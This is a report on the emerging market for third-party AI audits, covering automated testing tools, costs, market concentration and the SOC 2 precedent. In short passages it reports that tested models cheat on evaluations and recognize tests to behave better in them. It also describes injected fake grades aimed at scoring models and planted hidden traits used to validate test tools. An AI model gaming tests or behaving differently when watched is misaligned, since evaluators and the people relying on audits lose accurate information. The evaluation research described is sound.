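# The Market for Third-Party AI Audits as Testing Becomes Automated

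## What third-party AI audits are and how their market might divide

A third-party AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by an organization that is neither the developer nor the developer's customer. The auditor checks either one against stated claims or criteria and signs a conclusion. Accountants have long sold similar audits of companies' financial records. The market for AI audits is young, and the organizations that sell them include accounting firms, computer-security firms, and research groups that test models for dangerous abilities.

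Demand for third-party AI audits rose in the autumn of 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Software does a growing share of the testing that auditors rely on. One prediction is that routine checks will become cheap and interchangeable, while trust in difficult, high-stakes judgments will concentrate in a few evaluators.

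### Evaluation, audit and assurance

A hospital, for example, might want a chatbot to answer patients' questions about appointments and medicines. A software vendor sells the chatbot but licenses the underlying model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. For example, an evaluator might ask a hospital's chatbot 2,000 questions about drug doses and count the dangerous answers. An audit goes further. If the vendor claims that the chatbot never tells a patient to change a dose, the auditor checks that claim, reviews how the vendor tested it, and signs a conclusion. Assurance is the broader work of giving others justified confidence in a system, and it includes evaluations, audits, certificates and the hospital's own trial run.

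Definitions of "audit" and "evaluation" vary. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, defines an audit as an independent evaluation against transparent criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation broadly enough to cover organizations as well as models. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards. Others use "third-party assessment" as a general term for all of these activities, as in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

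The White House accord commits developers to bring in outside "auditors or evaluators" without defining who qualifies or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet this commitment with assessments of vastly different rigor. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who can audit, but the argument is still sound. A hospital told only that outsiders had "assessed" a model would not know whether they spent an afternoon with the public chatbot or three months with the developer's records.

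How much judgment an audit takes depends a good deal on its criteria. Where a standard exists, the auditor can give a yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether the vendor encrypts patient records. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* explains that where no standard exists, the audit may become an analysis of many factors, and readers then need to know its scope and method to understand the result. An audit of whether the chatbot is safe for a confused patient would be of this kind. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) describes a similar range, from open-ended exploration of possible harms to a check for one harm. Routine assurance is at the narrow end of this range and consists of repeated checks against known criteria, which many suppliers could carry out.

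Audits also differ in who does the checking. The vendor and the frontier developer are first parties when they test what they made. The hospital, as the customer, is the second party. A third party is neither. Usage varies, though. NTIA speaks of a "contracted second party", which might describe a testing firm that the vendor hires. On the reading more common in product certification, that firm is still a third party, even though the vendor chose it and pays it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems (2026)* uses a looser definition, requiring only that assessors be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include an employee from another department. So the hospital can't tell from the term "third party" alone who selected the assessor, who paid, or who could stop publication.

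### Producing evidence and judging it

An audit involves two jobs that call for different skills, producing test results and interpreting them. Suppose the 2,000 dosing questions yield 14 dangerous answers. To interpret that number, an auditor has to find out whether the questions resemble those that patients ask, whether the scoring missed anything, and whether a nurse reads the replies before they go out, none of which can be learned by running the same test again.

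Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls the two jobs "fact generation" and "evidence analysis", and doubts that one organization needs to do both. He suspects that when the risks are most serious, third parties will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the developer will report the rest, so the people who assess all the evidence will be several steps removed from those who ran any particular test. He classes dangerous-capability tests by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as fact generation, along with attempts by security specialists to break into a company's systems. He classes METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models as evidence analysis, and says METR's own Frontier Risk Report did both.

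The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, makes finer distinctions. An outside assessor can rerun the developer's tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from results to a safety conclusion. Assessors can also use their own methods. The Forum acknowledges that each approach has limits. Reviewing the methods will not catch errors that appear only when the test runs, and reading documents without using the system cannot match a dedicated attempt to break it. When one party runs the tests and another judges the results, the judge therefore misses what the tester missed.

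Shlegeris finds it odd that so many papers on auditing, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, treat the two kinds of work together. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Brundage and colleagues want an audit to cover both kinds but also allow subcontractors and consortia where one organization lacks the expertise. Several firms can supply the parts, provided that someone takes responsibility for the conclusion.

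Some sellers already divide the work this way. Schellman partners with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has its own standard for certifying AI agents. Schellman provides the audit, while AIUC provides the technical evaluations. Certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, with new tests every quarter. AIUC is also working with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants on an offering that combines this certification with SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a technology supplier's security controls. That offering is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

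If different firms sell the testing and the judgment of the results, the two jobs can have different prices. Software that generates and scores 2,000 questions lowers the cost of producing the number 14, but it may do much less to lower the cost of deciding whether 14 is acceptable for a hospital.

### Two markets

The hospital and its vendor belong to the market of companies that deploy AI. This market has many buyers, mostly small compared with a frontier developer, and they usually want one system checked in one setting. The framework in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* was first tried on two such systems, a tool that tags business documents in a large private company and another that helps a government agency allocate housing.

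Britain has the most useful figures on the size of the market. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. The government notes that third-party firms are a relatively small portion of that market. The related AI security market is also growing fast. Successive official studies cited in the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* found 66 providers in 2025 and 111 in 2026.

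*One year on* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, describes demand from investors who require assurance evidence before they invest, insurers who weigh it in coverage decisions, and procurement teams who write AI governance into contracts. The UK government called the quality of assurance services "currently unclear", and a year later techUK still found no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. Buyers face similar gaps. The nonprofit Fathom interviewed companies deploying AI, and its *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes capable organizations working largely from scratch, without shared standards or independent verification.

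The market among frontier developers looks quite different, with a handful of very large buyers and few sellers able to serve them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists the companies at the White House meeting on the accord as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which is best known for chips. The group of frontier developers can change, because Brundage and colleagues count as frontier any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum says that few third-party organizations exist to carry out rigorous and secure assessments at this level.

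The product also differs. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier audits, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor to audits that could rule out material deception by the company. They regard the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. Audits cost more at each higher level because the auditor takes less on trust. The buyer also usually chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. An evaluator that loses a frontier developer loses a large part of its possible customers, whereas one that loses a hospital vendor can find another.

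The two markets are connected. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Questioning the chatbot doesn't show the hospital's auditor how the developer trained the model or guards it against theft. Thousands of modest audits may therefore depend on a few large ones, and a mistake in a large one would carry over into every audit that relies on it. So the number of frontier evaluators matters somewhat even to a hospital that will never hire one.

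### The prediction as four premises

The prediction combines four claims, and each could be wrong separately.

1. **Automation makes routine testing cheap.** Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some of the costs of auditing while others remain. The premise needs only the routine part to become cheap.
2. **Cheap testing pushes the price of routine assurance toward cost.** This takes competition as well as low cost. The hospital has to regard one firm's certificate as a fair substitute for another's, which is what economists mean by commoditization. If its insurer accepts only one certificate, the issuer can automate the work and keep the savings.
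3. **Buyers who cannot judge quality rely on reputation, so high-stakes work gathers in few hands.** Assurance is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. A hospital that goes two years without an accident does not know whether its auditor was careful or it was lucky.
4. **Few evaluators and shared tools raise the risk of capture and shared error.** Capture means that a reviewer's judgment comes to serve the party under review instead of the people who rely on the review. Shared error is what happens when many reviewers use the same tests or assumptions and so miss the same things.

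The numbered steps depend on each other less than their order suggests. Reputation could concentrate high-stakes work in a few firms even if testing were not automated and stayed expensive. Auditors could also share errors in a market with many firms, since fifty competitors that license the same test software would overlook the same dangerous answer. Falling prices for routine checks would therefore be weak evidence that trust is concentrating in a few firms, and the two trends need to be measured separately.

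### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market. The simplest measure is the four-firm share, the combined percentage held by the four largest suppliers. It is easy to read, but it hides how those four compare with one another. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) corrects this by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding up the squares:

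HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with 25% of the market each give an index of 4 × 25², or 2,500. One firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 70² + 3 × 10², or 5,200. The four-firm share is 100% in both cases. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the index rises toward 10,000 as one supplier's share approaches 100%. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, which is four in the even market and just under two in the uneven one.

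Either measure depends on what one counts. In a hypothetical market, 50 general firms each carry out 20 hospital audits at £10,000 per audit, while two specialists each carry out three frontier audits at £5 million per audit. The general firms would carry out 1,000 of the 1,006 audits, but the specialists would earn £30 million of the £40 million in revenue.

| | Share of audits | Share of fees |
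|---|---|---|
| Two specialists together | 0.6% | 75% |
| Four largest firms | 8% | 76% |
| HHI | about 198 | 2,825 |

This trade is crowded and competitive when measured by number of audits, but two firms dominate it by value. Both descriptions are accurate, so people can choose whichever suits their argument. Similarly, the count of 524 companies in Britain doesn't show how value is divided among them. They average about £1.9 million of value added each, but if four of them accounted for half the total, the other 520 would average a little under £1 million.

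Measuring the two markets separately is useful because pooling them hides how much they differ. In the invented example, the hospital market has an HHI of 200 and the frontier market has one of 5,000, while the pooled figure is 2,825. The frontier figure is unstable, however, because it is based on only six audits. If one developer switches from one specialist to the other, the index rises to about 5,556. Fees can also be a poor measure of influence at the frontier, where evaluators depend on developers for access but only sometimes for money. An evaluator that charges nothing has a market share of zero by value, however much weight regulators and the public give to its findings.

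## Which parts of AI testing can be automated

By late 2026, software could write, run and mark a routine test with little human help. People still did most of the work of choosing what to test, getting access to a company's systems and staff, and deciding what the results meant. The first premise, that automation makes routine testing cheap, is therefore fairly accurate for systems like the hospital's chatbot. It is less accurate for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running programs, browsing websites or using other tools. The computing needed to test one agent can cost thousands of dollars, even without human supervision.

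### How an automated suite works

An automated test suite consists of tasks, a harness that runs the model on them, a scorer, a statistical summary and a report. One example is *Inspect*, free software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

The task set is usually a table. For the hospital's chatbot, each row would hold a patient's question about a medicine and either the right answer or grading instructions. The harness sends each question to the chatbot and logs the reply. UK AISI's *Running Evals* lists other jobs the harness can do, such as running many tests at once, recovering from crashes and stopping when a test reaches a spending limit.

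The scorer then marks each reply, and the software summarizes the marks. In the hospital example, 14 of the 2,000 answers were dangerous, a rate of 0.7%. The standard error, which measures how much that rate would vary from one random sample of questions to the next, is the square root of 0.007 × 0.993 / 2,000, or about 0.19 percentage points. The chatbot's failure rate on questions of this kind is probably between 0.3% and 1.1%.

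That range assumes the questions are independent. If they cover only 100 drugs, with 20 phrasings each, the failures will cluster around a few drugs and the true uncertainty will be larger. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* includes a clustered standard error for such cases, but someone has to notice that the questions are related before using it.

Small choices in the software affect the figure too. Inspect counts an answer as wrong if the model under test gives it in the wrong format, but leaves an answer out of the total if a scoring model returns something unreadable. In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, one of four answers is right, one is wrong and two get no score because the scoring failed, so the reported accuracy is 50%.

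Software can also fill in much of the report, though published reports often lack detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results on 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), only one party had reported a result.

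### Scoring by rule and by a second model

The cheapest way to score a test is with a rule. If the right answer is "500 mg", a program can look for that text in the reply, but it will mark "half a gram" as wrong unless someone has written the rule to accept it. Rules can also check what an agent did. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on patients' behalf in 47 simulated cases and scored them entirely by rule.

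Open-ended answers usually need a second model to mark them. Inspect gives this model the question, the reply and a grading criterion, and instructs it to reason before ending with a C for correct or an I for incorrect. Users can also choose a panel of models, in which case a grade counts only if more than half of them give it. If the user names no scoring model, the tested model marks its own answers, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*. The scoring model also reads the tested model's reply, which could contain a fake grade or instruction, so Inspect puts a random code around each reply to make such forgeries harder.

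On clearly specified tasks, good scoring models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) tested agents on healthcare administration and had human reviewers check 60 steps that GPT-5.4 had scored, without seeing its verdicts. Pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time, and reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 at the same rate.

That figure is less reassuring for the dosing test. *HealthAdminBench* chose 30 steps that the scorer had passed and 30 that it had failed, whereas only 14 of the chatbot's 2,000 answers are dangerous. A scorer that misjudged 6.7% of the 2,000 answers would make about 133 mistakes. Even one that was right 99% of the time would flag about 34 answers, 20 of them harmless. A pharmacist could read all 34 in an hour or so and discard the false alarms. A dangerous answer that the scorer missed would be much harder to find, because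 it would be among nearly 2,000 that nobody planned to read.

Agreement also drops when the criterion is less clear. *RECITE* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of proposed rules for who may join a clinical trial with those of ten experts. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-4o's kappa with the experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 that the experts reached with each other. When the question was only whether a rule was acceptable, kappa fell to 0.29. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better, but an audit often has to end in a similar yes-or-no judgment.

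*BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, checked GPT-5.4-mini's marks against one expert's. The model was good enough to replace a human marker on answers written by people, but it failed the same check on answers written by models, which are the kind that an AI audit has to mark. The study had few reviewers, so this difference may not hold up.

The reliability of automated scoring also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. Advice about medicines is probably closer to financial advice than to violence. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 healthcare studies, found that scoring models often agreed moderately to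 strongly with experts in the studies that compared them, but that reliability varied a great deal between tasks. It also warns that a scoring model may share weaknesses with the model it scores.

### Models that write the tests

Inspect can run a test that somebody has already written. Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools that began at Anthropic, use a model to write much of the test as well.

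Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company would control it. Petri is now in its third version. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a process that starts with a short written instruction, called a seed. For the hospital, a seed might be "see whether the chatbot will go along with a patient who wants to double a dose". One model, which Petri calls the "auditor", turns the seed into a scene, plays the patient and keeps the conversation going for up to 30 turns. If the chatbot resists, the auditor can go back and try another approach. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 traits, citing particular messages.

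The built-in set has more than 170 seeds, and a full run takes a few hours. Anthropic said at the tool's launch that a researcher could test an idea about a model with "only minutes of hands-on effort". That is plausible for one idea, but writing good seeds takes longer. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes brainstorming scenarios, trying drafts on several models, reading the transcripts and rewriting seeds that had misled the testing model. The finished seeds can produce many results. With 181 seeds, two testing models and three scorers, the developers got 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores for each model they tested.

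Petri explores widely, while Bloom, which Petri now incorporates, measures one behavior in depth. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) sets out four stages. A model studies a description of the behavior, invents scenarios likely to bring it out, and acts them out with the model under test. A scoring model then marks the conversations. Meridian Labs' *Evaluation* describes the same division between a testing model, a target and a scorer. Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behavior. Using Bloom, Gupta and colleagues took only a few days to devise and produce tests of four behaviors for 16 frontier models.

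The team checked Bloom in two ways. First, they used hidden instructions to give models ten odd traits, and Bloom could tell the altered model from the normal one in nine cases. The tenth trait was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often. Second, the team scored 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean they ranked the conversations in the same order. This is a good result from a small sample, but it probably makes Opus 4.1 look slightly better than it is, because the team had refined the scoring instructions based partly on that model's earlier mistakes.

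The choice of testing model can change the result a lot. For one of the planted traits, GPT-5 measured a gap of only about 1 point between the altered and normal models, while the other testing models measured gaps of about 6 points. An auditor who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was absent.

### What the newest tests cost to run

Automation replaces much of the labor with computing. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that runs agents through standard tests, built a harness that cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. It completed 21,730 runs for about $40,000, less than $2 each.

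Harder tasks can cost far more. *BABA-Bench* estimates that its 141 runs of Claude Opus 5 cost $770, about $5.50 each. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on AI research and development, the average cost per task ranged from $3.90 to $89.90 depending on the model. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, ran each model only once, following an earlier test where a run could cost thousands of dollars per model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, at about $9,500.

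Checking an agent's work can be expensive too. *Infrathon* (2026) asked agents to speed up the software that runs AI models. It budgeted 11,376 GPU-hours (hours of use of one specialized chip) for its 150 runs, including 6,768 for judging the results. Scoring took a smaller share in *PiSAs* (2026), a test of whether agents respect privacy. For the simplest kind of agent, it accounted for about $64 of the $182 total.

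One run is often too few to judge an agent's reliability. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on a single try to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating every run on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Researchers could cut the computing for older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the comparable saving for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports substantial savings, with little change in the rankings, from predicting whether a run will succeed and stopping it early.

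Cutting runs short can make a test badly understate what a model can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that agents solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. When UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest task the best models could reliably finish rose from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. UK AISI also estimates that tasks that would take a person a week need billions of tokens. At a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, each billion would add $1,000 to the cost of a single attempt.

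The hospital has little reason to worry about this. UK AISI found that every model stopped improving on HealthBench, a set of health questions, within its usual computing budget. Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a chatbot answering a question about doses has few ways to do that.

### Dividing an audit into tasks

Running the test is only one of the jobs in an audit, and automation has reached the others unevenly.

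| Task | Example in the hospital audit | How far software had taken it over by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Deciding that dose changes are the main danger | Partly: tools suggest scenarios, but people set the aim |
| Obtaining access | Getting the vendor's logs and time with its staff | Hardly at all |
| Building tests | Writing 2,000 patient questions | Largely: models draft and people revise |
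| Running tests | Putting the questions to the chatbot | Almost entirely |
| Checking scores | Finding out whether the 14 failures are real | Partly: models mark and people read samples |
| Interpreting results | Deciding whether 14 is too many | A little: models write summaries |
| Signing | Taking responsibility for the conclusion | Not at all |

Software helps auditors least with gaining access. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "auditors need access to people, primarily". He may be overstating the case, since a language model could now search the million documents. But it would find only what someone had written down, and a vendor's engineers may know about a problem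 that nobody documented. Chiodo also thinks that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which would make a frontier audit expensive however cheap the tests became.

Even the best-equipped evaluators still need people to check scores. Tested models sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up a solution online, which can inflate their scores. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that searches transcripts for cheating, but staff also review transcripts by hand for every capability result the institute publishes. Petri's scorer rates the quality of the test as well as the target's behavior, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to look at the quality ratings first and open the transcript when they are poor.

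Interpreting the scores is harder to automate because they have no fixed meaning. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends paying more attention to differences between runs than to the scores, since scoring models are more consistent than they are well calibrated. Those differences are useful to a developer, which mostly wants to know whether its new model is better than the old one. The hospital wants to know whether the chatbot is safe enough to use, and it can't determine that from a score of 3 out of 10.

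The hospital needs a firm to sign the conclusion, even if a model wrote every word, so that it can hold the firm responsible if the conclusion turns out to be careless.

### Outdated tests and the supply of experts

Even a good test suite becomes less useful as models improve. UK AISI reported that some of the latest models had reached the limit of what its narrow cybersecurity tests could measure. Other tests never quite measured what they were meant to. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service test. Models can also recognize some tests and behave better in them than in ordinary use.

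Replacing worn-out tests may require people who are hard to find. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make this argument with a simple model of a test score:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here *s* is the score, *q* is the model's real quality, and *B* is the validity of the test. The term ξ is a systematic error, which could arise if the model had seen the questions in training, and ε is random noise. Halving *B* quadruples the variance that noise adds to the score.

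*B* depends mainly on how many questions are near the limit of what the best models can answer. If every leading model answers the same 90 of 100 questions correctly, differences between them can appear only on the other ten. Leaked questions count for less because a model may remember the answers. As models improve, only a few experts can write useful questions, and Esposito and Zhang expect each replacement to cost more than the last. They also expect private companies to spend too little on good tests, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for them.

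The paper's evidence on scarcity comes from micro1, a platform for expert labor. It covers more than 1,000 credentialed professionals and shows a premium for evaluation work that takes a lot of judgment and is hard to reduce to rules. This is decent evidence that such experts are scarce now, but not that they will stay scarce. The model assumes that the cost of new questions rises steeply, and it ties a question's difficulty to the quality of the human evaluator behind it. If AI systems can write hard questions with checkable answers, the cost could level off or fall.

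Models are already taking over some expert judgment. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare pairs of research reports that AI systems had written. GPT-5.5's choice matched an individual expert's 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58%. There were only ten pairs, so the gap could be due to chance. Still, if experts agree only slightly more often than they would by guessing, it is hard to argue that an audit of such work needs an expert for every verdict.

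These studies still needed experts to score Bloom's 40 conversations and review the 60 steps in *HealthAdminBench*, to check whether a model could be trusted with the rest. This takes much less expert time than marking everything by hand, but it has to be repeated for each new subject, and probably for each new scoring model.

The shortage of hard questions also matters less to some buyers than to others. A hospital can use a dosing test to identify bad chatbots even if every good one passes and the test can't rank them. Any pharmacist can supply the right doses, and automation has made such a test cheap to run. Automation has done much less to lower costs for a frontier evaluator trying to find the limit of a new model's abilities, because that work requires long test runs and questions that few people can write.

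## Whether cheap testing turns routine AI assurance into a commodity

Cheap testing has lowered the price of some routine assurance, mostly where buyers needed a report to show someone else and didn't much mind who wrote it. The best evidence comes from two markets with a few years of history. The first is for SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine the security of technology suppliers, and where software took over much of the evidence gathering. The second is for bias audits of hiring tools, which New York City has required since July 2023, creating the market. Buyers in both can now get a report cheaply, but they often can't tell how good it is.

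### Cheaper work without cheaper prices

Automation reduces the labor in an audit, and standardization gives every auditor the same method, but neither guarantees that audits become a commodity. An auditor that automates a hospital's dosing test can keep charging the same fee. Auditors that all use the same 2,000 test questions have little reason to undercut one another if the hospital's insurer recognizes only a few auditors.

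Some invented figures show when the savings would reach the buyer. Suppose an auditor spends $500,000 building a test suite for medical chatbots, and then $3,000 per client to run it and review the results:

average cost = $500,000 / number of clients + $3,000

With 10 clients, the average cost is $53,000. With 500, it is $4,000.

The firm with 500 clients can charge more than $4,000. At $10,000 each, it would make a profit of $3 million, and a rival that built its own suite would need 72 clients at that price to cover its costs. If the rival looked like a threat, the first firm could cut its price to $5,000 and still make $500,000, while the rival would then need 250 clients to break even. Few investors would fund a second suite on those terms. A suite that is expensive to build and cheap to run therefore favors the firm with the most clients, and the price can stay well above $3,000 for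 as long as rivals stay away.

A free, open suite would change this. Anyone can already run tests with Inspect and Petri. If someone also published the medical questions, a new firm would have to pay only the $3,000, and firms could undercut each other until the price was just above that. So the second premise is much more plausible for open suites than for private ones, although someone still has to provide the $500,000, and more when the tests need replacing.

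Even then, the seller may be able to charge for its signature if the hospital's insurer recognizes the name or the law lets only certain people sign. Liability can cost the seller more than the testing. If one audit in 200 led to a $1 million claim against the auditor, the expected cost would be $5,000 per audit. A firm can avoid most of that cost and charge less by limiting its liability in the contract, but the hospital could then recover less if the audit were wrong.

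Auditors can charge more for access only when few of them have it. A vendor that wants a certificate will open its logs to almost any auditor it hires, so access probably adds little to the price of a routine audit. Access matters more at frontier developers, which let in few outsiders.

### The market for companies that deploy AI

Britain has 524 suppliers of AI assurance, but price competition may be weaker than that number suggests because many of them mainly do something else. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), by ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, puts the number of specialists at 84. The UK government estimates that the sector employs 12,500 people, or about 24 per supplier. Much of the supply also isn't independent, since AI developers provide most of it themselves, according to Kissin (2025) in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI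 products*.

The official figure of £1.01 billion is value added, roughly sales minus what firms spend on goods and services from suppliers. ICAEW calls it revenue, but revenue would be higher. ICAEW cites a government forecast that the market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035, while the government's later roadmap forecasts more than £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption come down.

None of these figures shows what an audit costs, and prices would be hard to compare. The government describes assurance services as often bespoke, and cites research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Tim Gordon, of the consultancy Best Practice AI, told ICAEW that there were "probably more assurers trying to work out what they should be doing" than doing it. AI assurance is still some way from being a commodity. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap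 Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the launch of a government-backed consortium meant to turn the work into a profession. Shared qualifications would make suppliers easier to compare, which should push prices down, unless so few people qualify that prices rise.

A sign-off from one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which dominate audits of large companies' accounts, has commercial value. In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC told Kissin that they were preparing AI assurance services and hoped their reputations in financial auditing would win them work. PwC was already checking whether some clients' chatbots gave accurate or biased answers. But Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, said that none of the four was ready to give complete assurance over a model, because an auditor could face large claims if the product failed and because models change over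 time.

His caution fits the liability example. A well-known, wealthy firm has more to lose from a bad certificate than a firm with little reputation or money, so it has to charge more or promise less. That leaves room at the bottom of the market for cheaper firms, whose testing isn't necessarily any worse.

Testing tools are also increasingly bundled into larger products instead of being priced separately. Amazon, Google and Microsoft include evaluation tools in the cloud services through which they sell access to models, so a vendor that already rents a model there can test its chatbot without buying another product. Larger security companies have also bought specialist testing firms. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. A test sold as part of a package doesn't have to make a profit by itself, which hurts firms that sell only tests.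 Bundling doesn't give the hospital an independent audit, though, because the company that supplies the tool may also be selling the model.

### SOC 2: falling prices and doubtful reports

SOC 2 is a useful precedent because software automated only part of the auditor's job. Auditors used to ask each client for dozens of screenshots or spreadsheets. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that compliance software now connects to the client's systems and collects the evidence automatically. Most of the software companies can't sign the report, because only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can.

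Audit prices fell as software took over much of the preparation. In Sacra's *Christina Cacioppo, CEO of Vanta, on the value of SOC 2 compliance*, Cacioppo, whose company is one of the best-known sellers of this software, recalls audit bills of $50,000 to $100,000, which startups refused to pay. The software put auditors under pressure to charge less, and some chose to do more audits at lower fees. Cacioppo has an obvious interest in this account, but accountants, who have the opposite interest, also complain of "intense fee pressures" in the *Journal of Accountancy*. Neither source gives a typical price today.

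It is harder to tell how the number of auditors has changed. Eva Pittas, president of the compliance company Thoropass, describes a "proliferation of audit firms" in the company's *Has SOC 2 been commoditized?*. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants surveyed more than 400 firms for *SOC survey results point to the value of SOC 1 and 2* (2023), which suggests there are many sellers, although a survey isn't a count of the firms that sign reports.

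The work may be more concentrated than the number of firms implies. Dozens of software companies now dominate the search results for SOC 2 and refer clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. Some of the marketing suggests thousands of reports per year. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a few firms with few examiners could sign many of the reports. In that case the accountants would be interchangeable, and the company that sends them clients would have the bargaining power. Turning the accountant's signature into a commodity could therefore concentrate the adjacent software market.

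Accountants also report a decline in quality. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says of some reports that "you can compare any five" and find them identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with the firms that write such reports, so it has a reason to complain. Still, identical reports are hard to defend when the companies' controls and risks differ.

A more serious case concerns Delve, a compliance software company. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a whistleblower alleged that Delve's platform generated audit conclusions before the period under review had ended and marked controls as effective when evidence was missing. If that is true, hundreds of companies may hold reports that don't reflect any real testing. Delve denies the allegations, saying that its materials were standard templates and that independent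 auditors are responsible for the final opinions.

Delve's defense may be correct under professional rules, but it relies heavily on auditors whose fees have been falling. An accountant who earns less per report has less time to question ready-made evidence. Carl Mayes of the AICPA says in the Journal of Accountancy article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms are "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms". The institute has been watching high-volume firms more closely and is considering a quality badge for firms that take part in a new scheme.

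None of this proves that the software made SOC 2 worse overall. The startups that turned down a $100,000 audit had no report at all, so even a cheap, modest examination may have improved their security. A large company that replaced a careful auditor with a fast one could easily have ended up worse off.

Expensive SOC 2 reports are still sold. Thoropass argues that only the low end of the market has become a commodity, and that reports from reputable firms still affect whether large customers trust a supplier. KPMG likewise tells buyers that an experienced auditor's judgment remains "irreplaceable". Both statements are advertising, but quality could plausibly matter to suppliers, because a customer can reject a report that looks like a template, and the supplier then has to pay for another. Suppliers therefore have a reason to buy good reports if their customers read them, but can buy the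 cheapest if customers only check that a report exists.

### New York's bias audits

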